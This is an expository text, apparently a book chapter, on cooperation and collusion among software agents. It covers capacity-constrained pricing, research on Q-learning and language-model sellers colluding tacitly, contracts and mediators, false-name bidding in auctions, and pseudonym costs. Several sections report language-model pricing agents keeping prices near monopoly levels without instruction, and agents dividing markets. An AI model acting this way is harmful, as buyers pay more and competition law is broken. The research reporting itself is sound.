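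Suppose two cloud firms rent out processor-hours. At a price of p, buyers want 120 − p hours, and each hour of capacity costs 30 to build. If the firms could add machines after the orders came in, they would undercut each other down to 30. If they must build first, each builds 30 hours and the price is 60. Neither firm then gains by cutting its price, because it has no more hours to sell. Each makes 30 × (60 − 30) = 900. If one firm built 40 hours instead, the price would fall to 50 and that firm would make only 800.

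Buyers pay twice as much here without any collusion. The price stays high because the firms cannot supply more once they see each other's prices. A seller of files can always make another copy, so it cannot credibly limit its supply in this way.

With more capacity, prices may never settle. *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* describes the Edgeworth cycle, in which firms undercut each other until the price war becomes too costly, one raises its price, the others follow and undercutting resumes. Suppose the two cloud firms already have 80 hours each, and the rival serves the buyers willing to pay most first. A firm that undercuts at a price of 5 brings in 80 × 5 = 400. It can make the same by charging 20 and selling 20 hours to the buyers its rival has no room for. Once undercutting would mean charging less than 5, the firm prefers to raise its price to 20, and the rival then raises its own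 to just under 20.

### When a high price can last

Sellers that meet repeatedly can punish undercutting. Suppose n equal sellers share the profit Π in every period. One that undercuts gets almost Π once, and then nothing if the others price at cost for ever. Keeping the high price is at least as good when

(Π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, and therefore δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

This is the grim-trigger threshold from the opening section with T = Π, R = Π/n and P = 0. It is 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three and 0.9 for ten. Π cancels out, so the size of the market doesn't make collusion easier or harder.

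Fast software satisfies the condition easily. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, sellers that change prices once a year have a δ of 0.952, which meets the condition for at most 21 sellers. If they see and respond to each other's prices every hour, the limit is about 180,000. But pricing at cost also remains an equilibrium, as mutual defection does in the cap game.

A seller with limited capacity gains little by undercutting a cartel's price, because it cannot serve many new customers. If its rivals' capacity is also limited, they cannot punish it as severely, because the buyers they leave unserved can still buy from it. In *Price Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints* (Brock and Scheinkman, 1985), adding a firm of fixed capacity can therefore raise or lower the highest price a cartel can enforce. The extra firm reduces each member's share of the cartel's profit, but it also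 increases what they lose if the cartel collapses.

The processor-hour market shows both effects. The table gives the lowest δ at which sellers can sustain a price of 60. This price maximises their joint revenue when the machines are already built and cost nothing to run.

| Capacity of each seller | Two sellers | Three sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 0 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 40 hours | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
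| 60 hours | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Three sellers that keep to the price of 60 make 1,200 each. With 30 hours of capacity, a seller makes 1,800 by undercutting and 900 per period in the price war that follows. With 40 hours, it makes 2,400 by undercutting but only 400 in the price war, and this harsher punishment lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.60. With 60 hours, it makes 3,600 by undercutting and nothing in the price war, and the larger gain from undercutting raises the threshold again. Compared with a 40-hour limit, unlimited capacity makes collusion easier for two sellers but harder for three or four.

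### Early pricing programs

*Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) describes IBM simulations of price wars among five sellers with no production costs. A quarter of the buyers checked one price, a quarter checked two and half checked all five. A cartel charging 0.50 would have earned each seller 0.05 per period.

One program, the undercutter, had full information about the market and always set the price that would be most profitable until another seller changed its price. Five undercutters drove the price down to about 0.02. At that point, each could earn more by charging 0.50 to the few buyers who checked only one seller, so the price jumped back up and the price war began again. Another program, the drifter, had no information about its rivals. It kept moving its price in the same direction until its profit fell, then reversed direction. The table shows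 what one seller earned against four others.

| | Four drifters | Four undercutters |
|---|---|---|
| One drifter | 0.0387 | 0.0136 |
| One undercutter | 0.0690 | 0.0337 |

These payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The uninformed drifters earned more as a group than the well-informed undercutters, but any one drifter would gain by switching to undercutting.

Kephart and colleagues also found that the undercutter that changed its prices fastest earned the most. If price quotes were free, they expected an arms race in which booksellers would use up the capacity of price-comparison sites with perhaps a billion requests a day. They suggested charging for each quote.

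Two Q-learners in the same study learned to end price wars early. Their prices never fell below 0.44, and they earned 0.125 and 0.117, compared with 0.089 each for two undercutters.

Twenty years later, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made the best-known case that such programs can collude. Their Q-learners sold similar but not identical products, chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last period's prices. On a scale where 0 is the profit from one-round competition and 100 per cent is the profit of a monopoly, two sellers reached 85 per cent, three 64 per cent and four 56 per cent. Learning took hundreds of thousands of periods, which made it doubtful that a real firm would let such a program finish learning.

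### Language-model sellers

A language model needs no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into almost the same market as Calvano's Q-learners. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales, and kept notes for itself. The agents had instructions to seek high long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and could not message each other. Within 300 periods, prices were above the competitive level.

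Fish and colleagues ran two sets of instructions 21 times each. The first set repeated that profit was the goal, while the second noted that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. Prices were clearly higher under the first set, and total profit came close to that of a monopoly. They report that their findings also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

These agents were identical, but real competitors may differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the sellers one feature at a time. The instructions told patient sellers, but not short-sighted ones, to maximise profit over a long horizon.

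| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two, one with less access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient, one a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, as theory predicts for differences in patience and information. Differences in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The results for four and five sellers agree with the threshold 1 − 1/n, which rises with the number of sellers n, but the result for three does not. Keppo and colleagues note that three sellers took longer than two to coordinate but could reach higher prices.

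In all these markets the products differed, so a seller could charge a little more than its rival and still keep some customers. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every sale, as in the file example. They compared two ways of using a language model. A detailed-history seller sees both sellers' prices from recent periods and sets a new price every period. A summary seller sees only a summary of its own results and, every 25 periods, states how often it will charge each price.

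Buyers kept 15 per cent of the gains from trade when two detailed-history sellers met, compared with 95 per cent when two summary sellers met. The total gain was the same in both cases, so the difference was a transfer from buyers to sellers.

The summary version queries the model far less often, so a firm might choose it to save computation, but that saving is not the main reason for its lower prices. In a market with differentiated products, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature of the detailed-history seller at a time. Letting it output probabilities instead of a single price had no effect, whereas hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half. Hiding the rival's prices does not always work. In one run, a seller that could not see its rival's price inferred from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, because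 the rival kept charging them.

Adding sellers had no consistent effect either. A market of three sellers with detailed histories went through repeated price wars, while a market of four settled on the highest price allowed. Each market ran only once, so chance may explain the difference.

None of these experiments compared limited with unlimited capacity. Brock and Scheinkman's prediction that capacity limits can make collusion easier or harder therefore remains untested for language-model sellers.

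### Cooperation over quantities

Agents can also keep prices up by producing less. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms run by language models sold several goods and divided the market among themselves, so each faced less competition in its own part.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) followed two Gemini agents through a Cournot game round by round. Each agent chose a quantity and earned that quantity × (15 − total quantity). If the agents are sellers without costs, 15 − total quantity is the price.

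| | Quantity each | Price | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Joint optimum | 3.75 | 7.5 | 28.1 |

Both agents began with an output of 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round and 3.75 in the third, when the other cut to 4. By the fifth round, both were producing 3.75. An agent can then earn a profit of 31.6 by deviating to 5.625, which leaves its partner with 21.1. When the experimenters forced one agent to do this, the other raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first had cut back. In a game of known length, an agent raised its output to 4.5 in the ninth round and played its best response in the tenth and last. Backward induction thus affected the last two rounds but did not prevent cooperation in the earlier ones.

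In the other game, agents bid for network capacity and received it in proportion to their bids. In equilibrium, two agents each bid 0.5, get half the capacity and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9, and the network's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2. In one run, the agents cut their bids to 0.1 and 0.2 within two rounds.

Yao and colleagues gave the agents a good deal of help in cooperating. In the cooperative prompt they print for the network game, they tell the agent that lower bids would benefit everyone, and advise it to signal with a low bid and punish a partner that exploits it. Agents told only to maximise their total over all rounds changed their moves very slowly. With more than two agents, cooperation also broke down when each could see only the total of the choices, not the individual ones.

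### Collusion or a failure to learn?

Sellers may keep prices high because they expect rivals to punish a cut, or because they have not discovered that a cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues count only the first as collusion. They point to a 2008 experiment in which Q-learners in a Cournot market restricted their output even when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Such agents cannot punish rivals, yet they restricted output even more than agents that could, so they had probably just learned badly.

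Calvano and colleagues tested their Q-learners by forcing one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both usually returned to the old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the cut lowered the total discounted profit of the Q-learner that made it. The profit gain also fell from over 80 to 16 per cent when δ was reduced to 0.35, as one would expect if the threat of punishment were keeping prices high. Only about half the sessions ended with both Q-learners playing an exact best response, though the average loss from this was just 0.2 per cent. When δ fell below 0.35, profits rose slightly again, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

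When goods are identical, most standard learning programs end up setting prices close to the competitive level if they run long enough. Bichler and colleagues paired seven such programs in every combination for ten million periods, and prices ended near cost in 25 of the 28 pairings. Two copies of a program called UCB, which favours prices that might still turn out to be profitable, stayed close to the highest price allowed. UCB records only its own profit at each price and cannot react to a particular price cut by its rival, so the high prices are more likely due to a failure to learn than to collusion.

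The evidence on language models is mixed. Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of their runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about retaliation affects how these agents set prices. Language models can also find the competitive outcome. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), a language model gradually converged to the Nash equilibrium when the other firm always played it, but two language models facing each other kept prices above the equilibrium level.

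Yet these sellers also charge high prices when no threat could explain them. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) ran five markets with GPT-6-Luna. In three, both sellers settled near or moderately below the monopoly price, and in the other two they stayed above it. When the experimenters replaced a seller in one of the three markets where sellers colluded, the newcomer opened above the monopoly price, even though it had no history with its rival. Prices above the monopoly price reduce the sellers' own profit. Sellers in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) colluded more when they could send each other messages, but often earned less when they did.

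Some language-model sellers also do not punish rivals that undercut them. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, a detailed-history seller charged the maximum price in each of the last 100 periods, even though its rival undercut it in a third of them and took 66 per cent of the profit. The market price stayed near the monopoly level, so the undercutting did not help buyers.

The cause of a high price matters to buyers mainly because it affects how long the price will last. If a high price depends on a seller's mistake, a better program can undercut it. Bichler and colleagues set a language model with a detailed price history against a learning program that could calculate what every possible price would have earned. The program stayed just below the language model's price and took 71 per cent of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods the language model gave up its high price,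 and both prices fell to roughly half the permitted maximum.

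## Contracts, mediators and auctions, and what they need to be scarce

Two sellers who want to keep prices high could sign a contract that fines whichever undercuts the other. Competition law generally forbids such contracts because buyers would pay more, but similar contracts can help agents whose cooperation harms nobody. A contract is one kind of mechanism, a set of rules added to an interaction to change what agents gain from each action. Mechanisms can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents that meet only once, but they rely on things that agents cannot produce freely, such as money, binding promises or new names.

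### A contract for the cap game

Suppose Bill and Rose sign a contract for the cap game under which anyone who keeps a cap pays the other player 1.5. If only one player keeps a cap, that player ends up with 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the other gets 1.5 instead of 0. If both keep their caps, the payments cancel out.

| | Rose hands over | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bill hands over | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Bill keeps | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

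If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 2 by doing the same and 1.5 by keeping his. If she keeps hers, he gets 1.5 by handing his over and 1 by keeping it. Handing it over is better by 0.5 in both cases. Any payment above 1 makes handing it over the better choice, because a player gains 1 by keeping the cap. When both players cooperate, neither pays the other.

Bill and Rose also have to decide whether to sign the contract. If it takes effect only when both sign, and Bill expects Rose to sign, he gets 2 by signing and 1 by refusing. But if he expects her to refuse, his signature changes nothing, so it is still an equilibrium for both to refuse and then defect.

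Payments can also produce cooperation where only one side benefits from the action itself. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent can either earn 1 for itself or let a second agent earn 10. If the second agent commits to paying 5 for this, both end up with 5. Without payments, the first agent could never earn more than 1 in a round, however often the two met.

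A contract needs someone to enforce it. Once Bill has kept his cap, he gains nothing by paying, and if he signed under a throwaway name, Rose may not be able to find him. He could instead leave 1.5 with a third party beforehand and get it back if he cooperates. His name then no longer matters, but the deposit ties up money. An agent with 1,000 such contracts open needs 1,500 units on deposit.

The enforcer must also find out who defected, and the ease of copying software can help. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a regulator that wants to ban a harmful trading strategy but cannot easily detect it in the real market. The regulator runs copies of the trading agents in simulated markets, where the strategy is easier to spot, and charges real fines for using it there. Suppose it runs nine simulations for every real session. An agent that cannot tell them apart has to use the strategy in all ten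 or in none, so a fine per simulation of more than a ninth of the strategy's real profit makes it unprofitable.

### A mediator for the same game

A mediator is a third party that follows a public plan to act for any agent that delegates to it. In the cap game, the mediator could hand over both caps if both players delegate. If only one does, it could keep that player's cap on that player's behalf. Each player can now hand over their cap, keep it, or delegate the decision.

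| | Rose delegates | Rose keeps | Rose hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill delegates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bill keeps | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bill hands over | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Bill does at least as well by delegating as by either alternative, whatever Rose does. If she delegates, he gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 otherwise. If she plays for herself, the mediator keeps Bill's cap, just as Bill would have done. But delegating helps only if the other player delegates too, so there is still an equilibrium in which both ignore the mediator and keep their caps.

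The mediator works like a pair of programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, except that the agents' own code can differ. It needs no money, but the players must be unable to overrule it. If Bill could delegate and then take his cap back, he would get 3. Tewolde and colleagues mention road traffic as an application, since a navigation system chooses routes for all the drivers who follow it.

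### One theorem for four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues compare contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation. With repetition, an agent keeps the same partner and remembers what happened, while with reputation it meets new partners each round and sees a record of their past behaviour.

Their theorem applies to any game that has an equilibrium s* and another combination of actions, a, that gives every player more than s* does. In the cap game, s* is mutual defection and a is mutual cooperation. By the theorem, each mechanism has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which players earn the payoffs from a. A subgame-perfect equilibrium remains an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, so it contains no threat that a player would rather not carry out. For repetition and reputation, the result also requires a high enough probability δ of another round.

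All the proofs adapt grim trigger: everyone plays a, and any deviation leads to s*.

- With a contract, each player who plays their part in a collects an amount M from every other player. M is larger than any gain from deviating, so playing one's part is best whatever the others do.
- With a mediator, the plan is to play a for everyone if all delegate, and otherwise to play s* for those who did.
- With reputation, every agent starts out labelled good and becomes bad only by failing to play its part when all its partners are good. Punishing a bad partner therefore does not damage an agent's own name.

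The reputation proof requires players to know more than their current partner's past moves. If Rose kept her cap last round, Bill has to know whether her previous partner deserved it, which depends on what that partner had done earlier and to whom. Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result for players who see only their current partner's past moves, in which the threats need not be credible.

The theorem does not rule out bad outcomes, because under every mechanism it is still an equilibrium for all agents to defect throughout and reject any contract they are offered.

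### What six language models did

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models played four social dilemmas:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the cap game.
- The Traveler's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the service-quality game in the opening section. Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 and earn the lower of the two, but if the prices differ, the cheaper seller gains 2 and the other loses 2.
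- A trust game, in which an investor who has already put in $1 decides whether to add $4. The partner's business quadruples the money, and the partner either splits the proceeds or keeps them.
- A public goods game for three agents, each with one unit to contribute to a pot that grows by half.

When the mechanism was a contract or a mediator, each model first proposed one. The models then voted for every proposal they approved of, and only the winning proposal was offered to them. If all the proposals had been offered at once, the models would have needed to coordinate on one of several similar options.

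With repetition and reputation, δ was 0.8 and the models had access to the last three rounds. In theory, this was enough to make cooperation worthwhile. A player who defects in the cap game gains 1, but then loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 over three rounds of mutual defection instead of cooperation.

The table puts payoffs on a scale where 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average payoff after simulated selection.

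| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Public goods | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 | – |
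| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, five of the six models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

Contracts had the highest average, but almost all their advantage over mediation came from the public goods game. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, and a plan that requires everyone to delegate is more likely to fail with three agents than with two. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one option was always best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The models accepted winning contracts more reliably than they delegated to winning mediators. In the trust game, repetition did better than both contracts and mediation.

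One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as holding back, whatever the others did. The models were worse at designing contracts for the trust game, where Claude succeeded 83 per cent of the time and every other model between 50 and 67 per cent.

Contracts can also redistribute payoffs between agents, which an average across agents doesn't show. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude earned 0.85 on average, less than the 1 it would have kept if nobody had contributed, while Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 each agent gets under full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, though its payoff varied widely between repeats.

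### Why reputation did badly

Under the theorem, reputation has the same potential as the other mechanisms, but reputation achieved much less. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, so cooperation earned no reward. When a partner had defected, the models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time, which meant a defection could spread from partner to partner.

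Giving models the records of earlier partners lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.23, although the records should help them tell a justified punishment from a betrayal. Showing fewer past rounds improved cooperation under reputation, which suggests that the models handled long histories poorly. Lowering δ also improved it, although that should have weakened the incentive to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues have no explanation for the effect of δ.

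Reputation worked well where there was no temptation to defect. In a Stag Hunt where hunting together earned each player 5, models averaged 4.96 when they saw only their partner's record, compared with 3.67 without a mechanism and 4.33 with contracts. GPT-4o and Qwen did little better with contracts than without, possibly because contracts complicated a simple problem for them.

### What selection added

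Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection by starting with equal shares of the six models and letting those with higher payoffs spread for 1,000 steps, using a version of the replicator equation. Without a mechanism, selection lowered the average from 0.07 to 0.02 by removing the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it raised the average almost to 1. Models that defected or misunderstood the rules earned less and lost share, which left the others with better partners. They could not run this test for reputation, because partners changed every round and no pairing had a fixed payoff.

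The figures near 1 apply to a population that started with several models able to use the mechanism. The simulation did not introduce new strategies designed to exploit the mechanism or start from a population in which everyone rejected contracts. None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026. Each combination of models, game and mechanism had only three repeats, so differences between individual pairings may be due to chance. The averages are more reliable because they combine more than 50,000 decisions.

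### Contracts among reinforcement learners

Reinforcement learners can use contracts too. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani (2024) let one agent propose a binding contract that transfers reward depending on what the agents do. The other agents can accept or reject it. In a common-pool game like Harvest, for example, a contract could fine an agent for taking the last apple in a patch.

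They prove that if the agents can see everything relevant and have a wide enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the group's total reward. This is stronger than Tewolde and colleagues' theorem, which shows only that a good equilibrium exists. The difference comes from the order of moves. Suppose Rose proposes a contract for the cap game and Bill then decides whether to sign. Bill gets 1 without a contract, so he accepts any contract that gives him more. Rose knows this, so she has no reason to settle for mutual defection.

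But Rose also has no reason to share the gain. She can offer the fine of 1.5 for keeping a cap, together with a fixed fee of 0.9 that Bill pays her whatever happens. Both hand over their caps, and Rose ends up with 2.9 and Bill with 1.1. The total of 4 is the highest possible, but nearly all the gain from cooperation goes to Rose, who made the offer.

Haupt and colleagues tested contracts in one-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a common-pool resource. A wider choice of contracts can raise the highest total reward the agents can achieve, but it also gives them more to explore before they find a good contract, so the researchers developed a training method for this problem. In these experiments the environment transfers reward automatically, so an agent cannot default. The transfer always matters to the agent because it is in the same units as the agent's goal.

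### An auction that makes honesty pay

An auctioneer with scarce goods often wants to give them to the bidders who value them most, but bidders may lie about their values. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule removes the incentive to lie, provided that each bidder has only one name. The auctioneer asks for bids on every combination of goods and chooses the allocation with the highest total value. Each winner then pays for the loss it causes the others:

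payment = (the others' best total without this bidder) − (the others' total in the chosen allocation).

With a single good, this is the second-highest bid. A bidder's gain under the rule is

own value + the others' total in the chosen allocation − the others' best total without this bidder.

A bidder cannot influence the last term. If the bidder reports its value truthfully, the first two terms add up to the total that the auctioneer maximises. A false report can only lead the auctioneer to choose an allocation that makes this sum lower.

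Suppose the goods are a processor's morning slot, A, and its afternoon slot, B. Agents X and Y each have a job that needs both slots, so one slot alone is worth nothing to either of them. X values the pair at 10 and Y values it at 8. If both bid their true values, X wins and pays 8, which is what Y would have gained from the slots without X.

### Bidding under two names

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies what happens when one bidder enters under several names, for example with several e-mail addresses. In the processor auction, Y could enter as two agents, with Y₁ bidding 9 for A and Y₂ bidding 9 for B.

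Y₁ and Y₂ bid a total of 18 and X bids 10, so the auctioneer gives the slots to the two names. Without Y₁, the best allocation would give both slots to X, for a total of 10. With Y₁ present, the others get 9, because Y₂ wins B. Y₁ therefore pays 10 − 9 = 1, and Y₂ pays 1 for the same reason.

| | Y bids honestly | Y bids under two names |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | X | Y |
| Value of the slots to the winner | 10 | 8 |
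| Seller's revenue | 8 | 2 |
| X's gain | 2 | 0 |
| Y's gain | 0 | 6 |

Each name's high bid makes the other name look less harmful to the rest. If Y had bid 10 under each name, it would have paid nothing. But Y needs a rough idea of X's value to avoid overpaying. If X's value were 17, bids of 9 would still win, but each name would pay 17 − 9 = 8, so Y would pay 16 for slots worth 8 to it.

No change to the payments can fully solve this problem. Suppose Z wants only the morning slot, W wants only the afternoon slot, and each values their slot at 9. Their honest bids are identical to the false bids from Y₁ and Y₂, so the auctioneer cannot tell them apart. An efficient auction has to give the slots to Z and W, because that creates a value of 18, but it should refuse them to Y. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no combinatorial auction can always be efficient and also leave bidders with nothing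 to gain from false names.

They also find that the VCG rule is safe if an additional bidder never adds more to the total value when more bidders are already present. The processor auction fails this condition because adding Y₁ to X alone adds nothing, but adding Y₁ when Y₂ is also there raises the total from 10 to 18. The condition holds when the goods are identical processor-hours and each extra hour is worth less to a bidder than the one before. False names are a danger mainly when bidders need goods in combination.

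Selling everything as one bundle to the highest bidder at the second-highest price is a simple way to remove the danger. A second name cannot help Y, because one name has to buy the whole bundle. The result is efficient when X bids against Y, but when X bids against Z and W, X wins with a bid of 10 and the slots produce 10 units of value instead of 18.

*Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposes a compromise. In advance, the auctioneer sets minimum prices and the possible ways of dividing the goods, and then splits a bundle only if nobody will pay enough for it whole. Bidders gain nothing from lying or using false names. In simulations, the protocol allocated goods more efficiently than the single-bundle rule, though not always with full efficiency.

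### Why newcomers have to pay

Reputation also weakens when agents can freely take new names, even if they interpret records perfectly. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model a large population that pairs up at random each period to play the cap game, with 1 subtracted from every payoff. Mutual cooperation therefore earns 1 and mutual defection 0. After each period, newcomers replace a share α of the players, so players stay for 1/α periods on average. Everyone can see each name's past actions.

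If players cannot change their names, they can cooperate with newcomers and refuse to cooperate for one period with anyone who has just broken the rule. This sustains almost full cooperation, apart from occasional mistakes. If players can change names freely, a player can defect, get a payoff of 2, return as a newcomer and defect again.

Grim trigger could deter cheats if the whole population played it, but in a large population someone would soon defect by mistake or out of malice, and cooperation would end for good.

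Friedman and Resnick's alternative is to make newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with established players, who defect against it with probability q. Dues deter a cheat because it has to pay them again each time it returns. Ignoring mistakes, the necessary q follows from a short calculation:

1. Defecting once gains a player 1.
2. In the next period, a newcomer meets an established player with probability 1 − α. Paying dues lowers its payoff from 1 to −1, so it expects to lose 2q(1 − α).
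3. A player that keeps its old name meets a newcomer with probability α and collects dues with probability q, which adds αq.
4. Having a new name therefore lowers the expected payoff by 2q(1 − α) + αq = q(2 − α).
5. The player is still there to suffer this loss with probability 1 − α. Defection doesn't pay if q(1 − α)(2 − α) ≥ 1.

Each time a newcomer pays dues, the pair earns 1 in total instead of 2. The average loss per player per period is then α/(2 − α).

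| Average stay | Probability of paying dues to an established player | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 periods | 51% | 0.5% |
| 10 periods | 58% | 5.3% |
| 4 periods | 76% | 14.3% |

Long-lived agents lose little because they pay dues only once. If agents stay for fewer than about 2.6 periods on average, q would have to be greater than 1, so dues cannot deter cheating. Software agents that their owners create for a single task and then delete would fall below this limit unless they inherited a lasting name.

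Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where mistakes happen, no equilibrium does substantially better than one in which newcomers are distrusted. This distrust is wasteful because it also falls on honest newcomers, who can't be told apart from cheats returning under new names. On eBay, for instance, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer immediately.

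### Fees and permanent names

An entry fee for each name can replace dues. The fee isn't lost, since someone else receives it, so newcomers can be full partners from their first day. But the same fee matters more to some agents than to others.

Friedman and Resnick give an example in which players stay for 10 periods on average and the rich care about money only a hundredth as much as the poor. A player gains 1 by cheating once, and a cheat has a 90 per cent chance of staying long enough to need a new name. To deter the rich, a fee F must satisfy 0.9 × 0.01 × F ≥ 1, so it must be at least 111. The poor expect to earn 10 over their whole stay, so they will not pay more than that. A fee of 10 feels like only 0.1 to the rich, so they would go on cheating.

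Dividing the fees among the players does not solve this, because those who stay only briefly would not get their money back, and others might stay just to collect a share of the fees.

Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single permanent name for each community. A trusted intermediary checks who is asking and certifies one name without learning what it is. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope that holds a letter and carbon paper. The carbon copies the signature onto the letter, so the applicant can take out a signed letter that the intermediary has never read. Cryptographers can do the same with digital signatures. If players cooperate only with holders of permanent names, everyone has a reason to get one, and cheats can no longer start again under a new name.

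This system protects privacy while holding people accountable for what they do under a name. Ford and Strauss similarly argue that bad behaviour online usually happens because people can discard their identities, not because they are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", events that people attend in person to receive one online identity each, which works because nobody can be in two places at once.

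Software can't show up in person to claim a name, and a limit of one name per program would mean little when an owner can run a thousand copies. The name would have to belong to the owner, who would be responsible for every copy. Somebody would have to run the identity checks, and people without the right documents might be excluded. An owner could also pay others to use their names, so the checks would make extra identities expensive but wouldn't prevent them.

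### Keeping something scarce

Abundance can make contracts useless by making money worthless. If a unit of money is worth v to Bill and Rose, the fine of 1.5 deters them only when 1.5v is more than 1. Under the logarithmic utility used earlier, deterring an agent with twice the wealth takes twice the fine. If the agents already have everything that money can buy, v is zero and no fine can deter them.

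Agents without resource limits may still have something to compete for. Two radio transmitters that share a channel and have free electricity would both gain by stopping after 6 hours instead of 10, but fines might not deter them. Because a clear channel is still scarce, a contract could instead take channel hours away from an agent that transmits too long. A mediator that controls both transmitters needs no payment, provided that neither agent can take back control. Both solutions fail if agents can register as many names as they like, since an agent with two registered transmitters could claim 12 hours.

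The scarcity a mechanism needs does not have to be physical. A bank balance is a number in a file that anyone could copy, but money remains scarce because the bank accepts only its own record. Similarly, a registry that issues one name to each owner can keep identities scarce, even when the programs that use them take almost no resources to copy.

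## Where evolutionary models fit software agents and where they fail

Tewolde and colleagues tested which mechanisms would last by letting language models with higher payoffs spread through a simulated population, as if they were breeding. Real populations of language models change because engineers train the models, customers choose between them, and some agents pick up habits from others, not because the models breed. Evolutionary models can predict how these processes affect cooperation only to the extent that they resemble natural selection.

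### Three conditions

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. Members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble the earlier ones they come from (inheritance), and some kinds must leave more successors than others (differences in reproduction). Suppose a server replaces its agents each week with copies of them, making more copies of the high scorers. If agents that refuse to share processor time score higher, they become a larger fraction of the population. That fraction would not grow, except by chance, if all the agents were alike, if the copies shared or refused at random, or if the server chose which agents to copy at random.

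None of these three conditions requires DNA, so software can meet them. But they are easy to meet, and Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that a process can meet all three and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. Copying may be more or less exact, changes may be small or large, and traits may pass only from parent to offspring or between unrelated lines. They think the most important difference is whether whoever does the selecting can look ahead.

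### Training a single model

Gradient descent changes a model's parameters in small steps that reduce its error or raise its reward. Each version replaces the one before, so training one model doesn't produce the population of different versions that natural selection requires. Processor time limits how long training lasts, but the versions don't compete for it.

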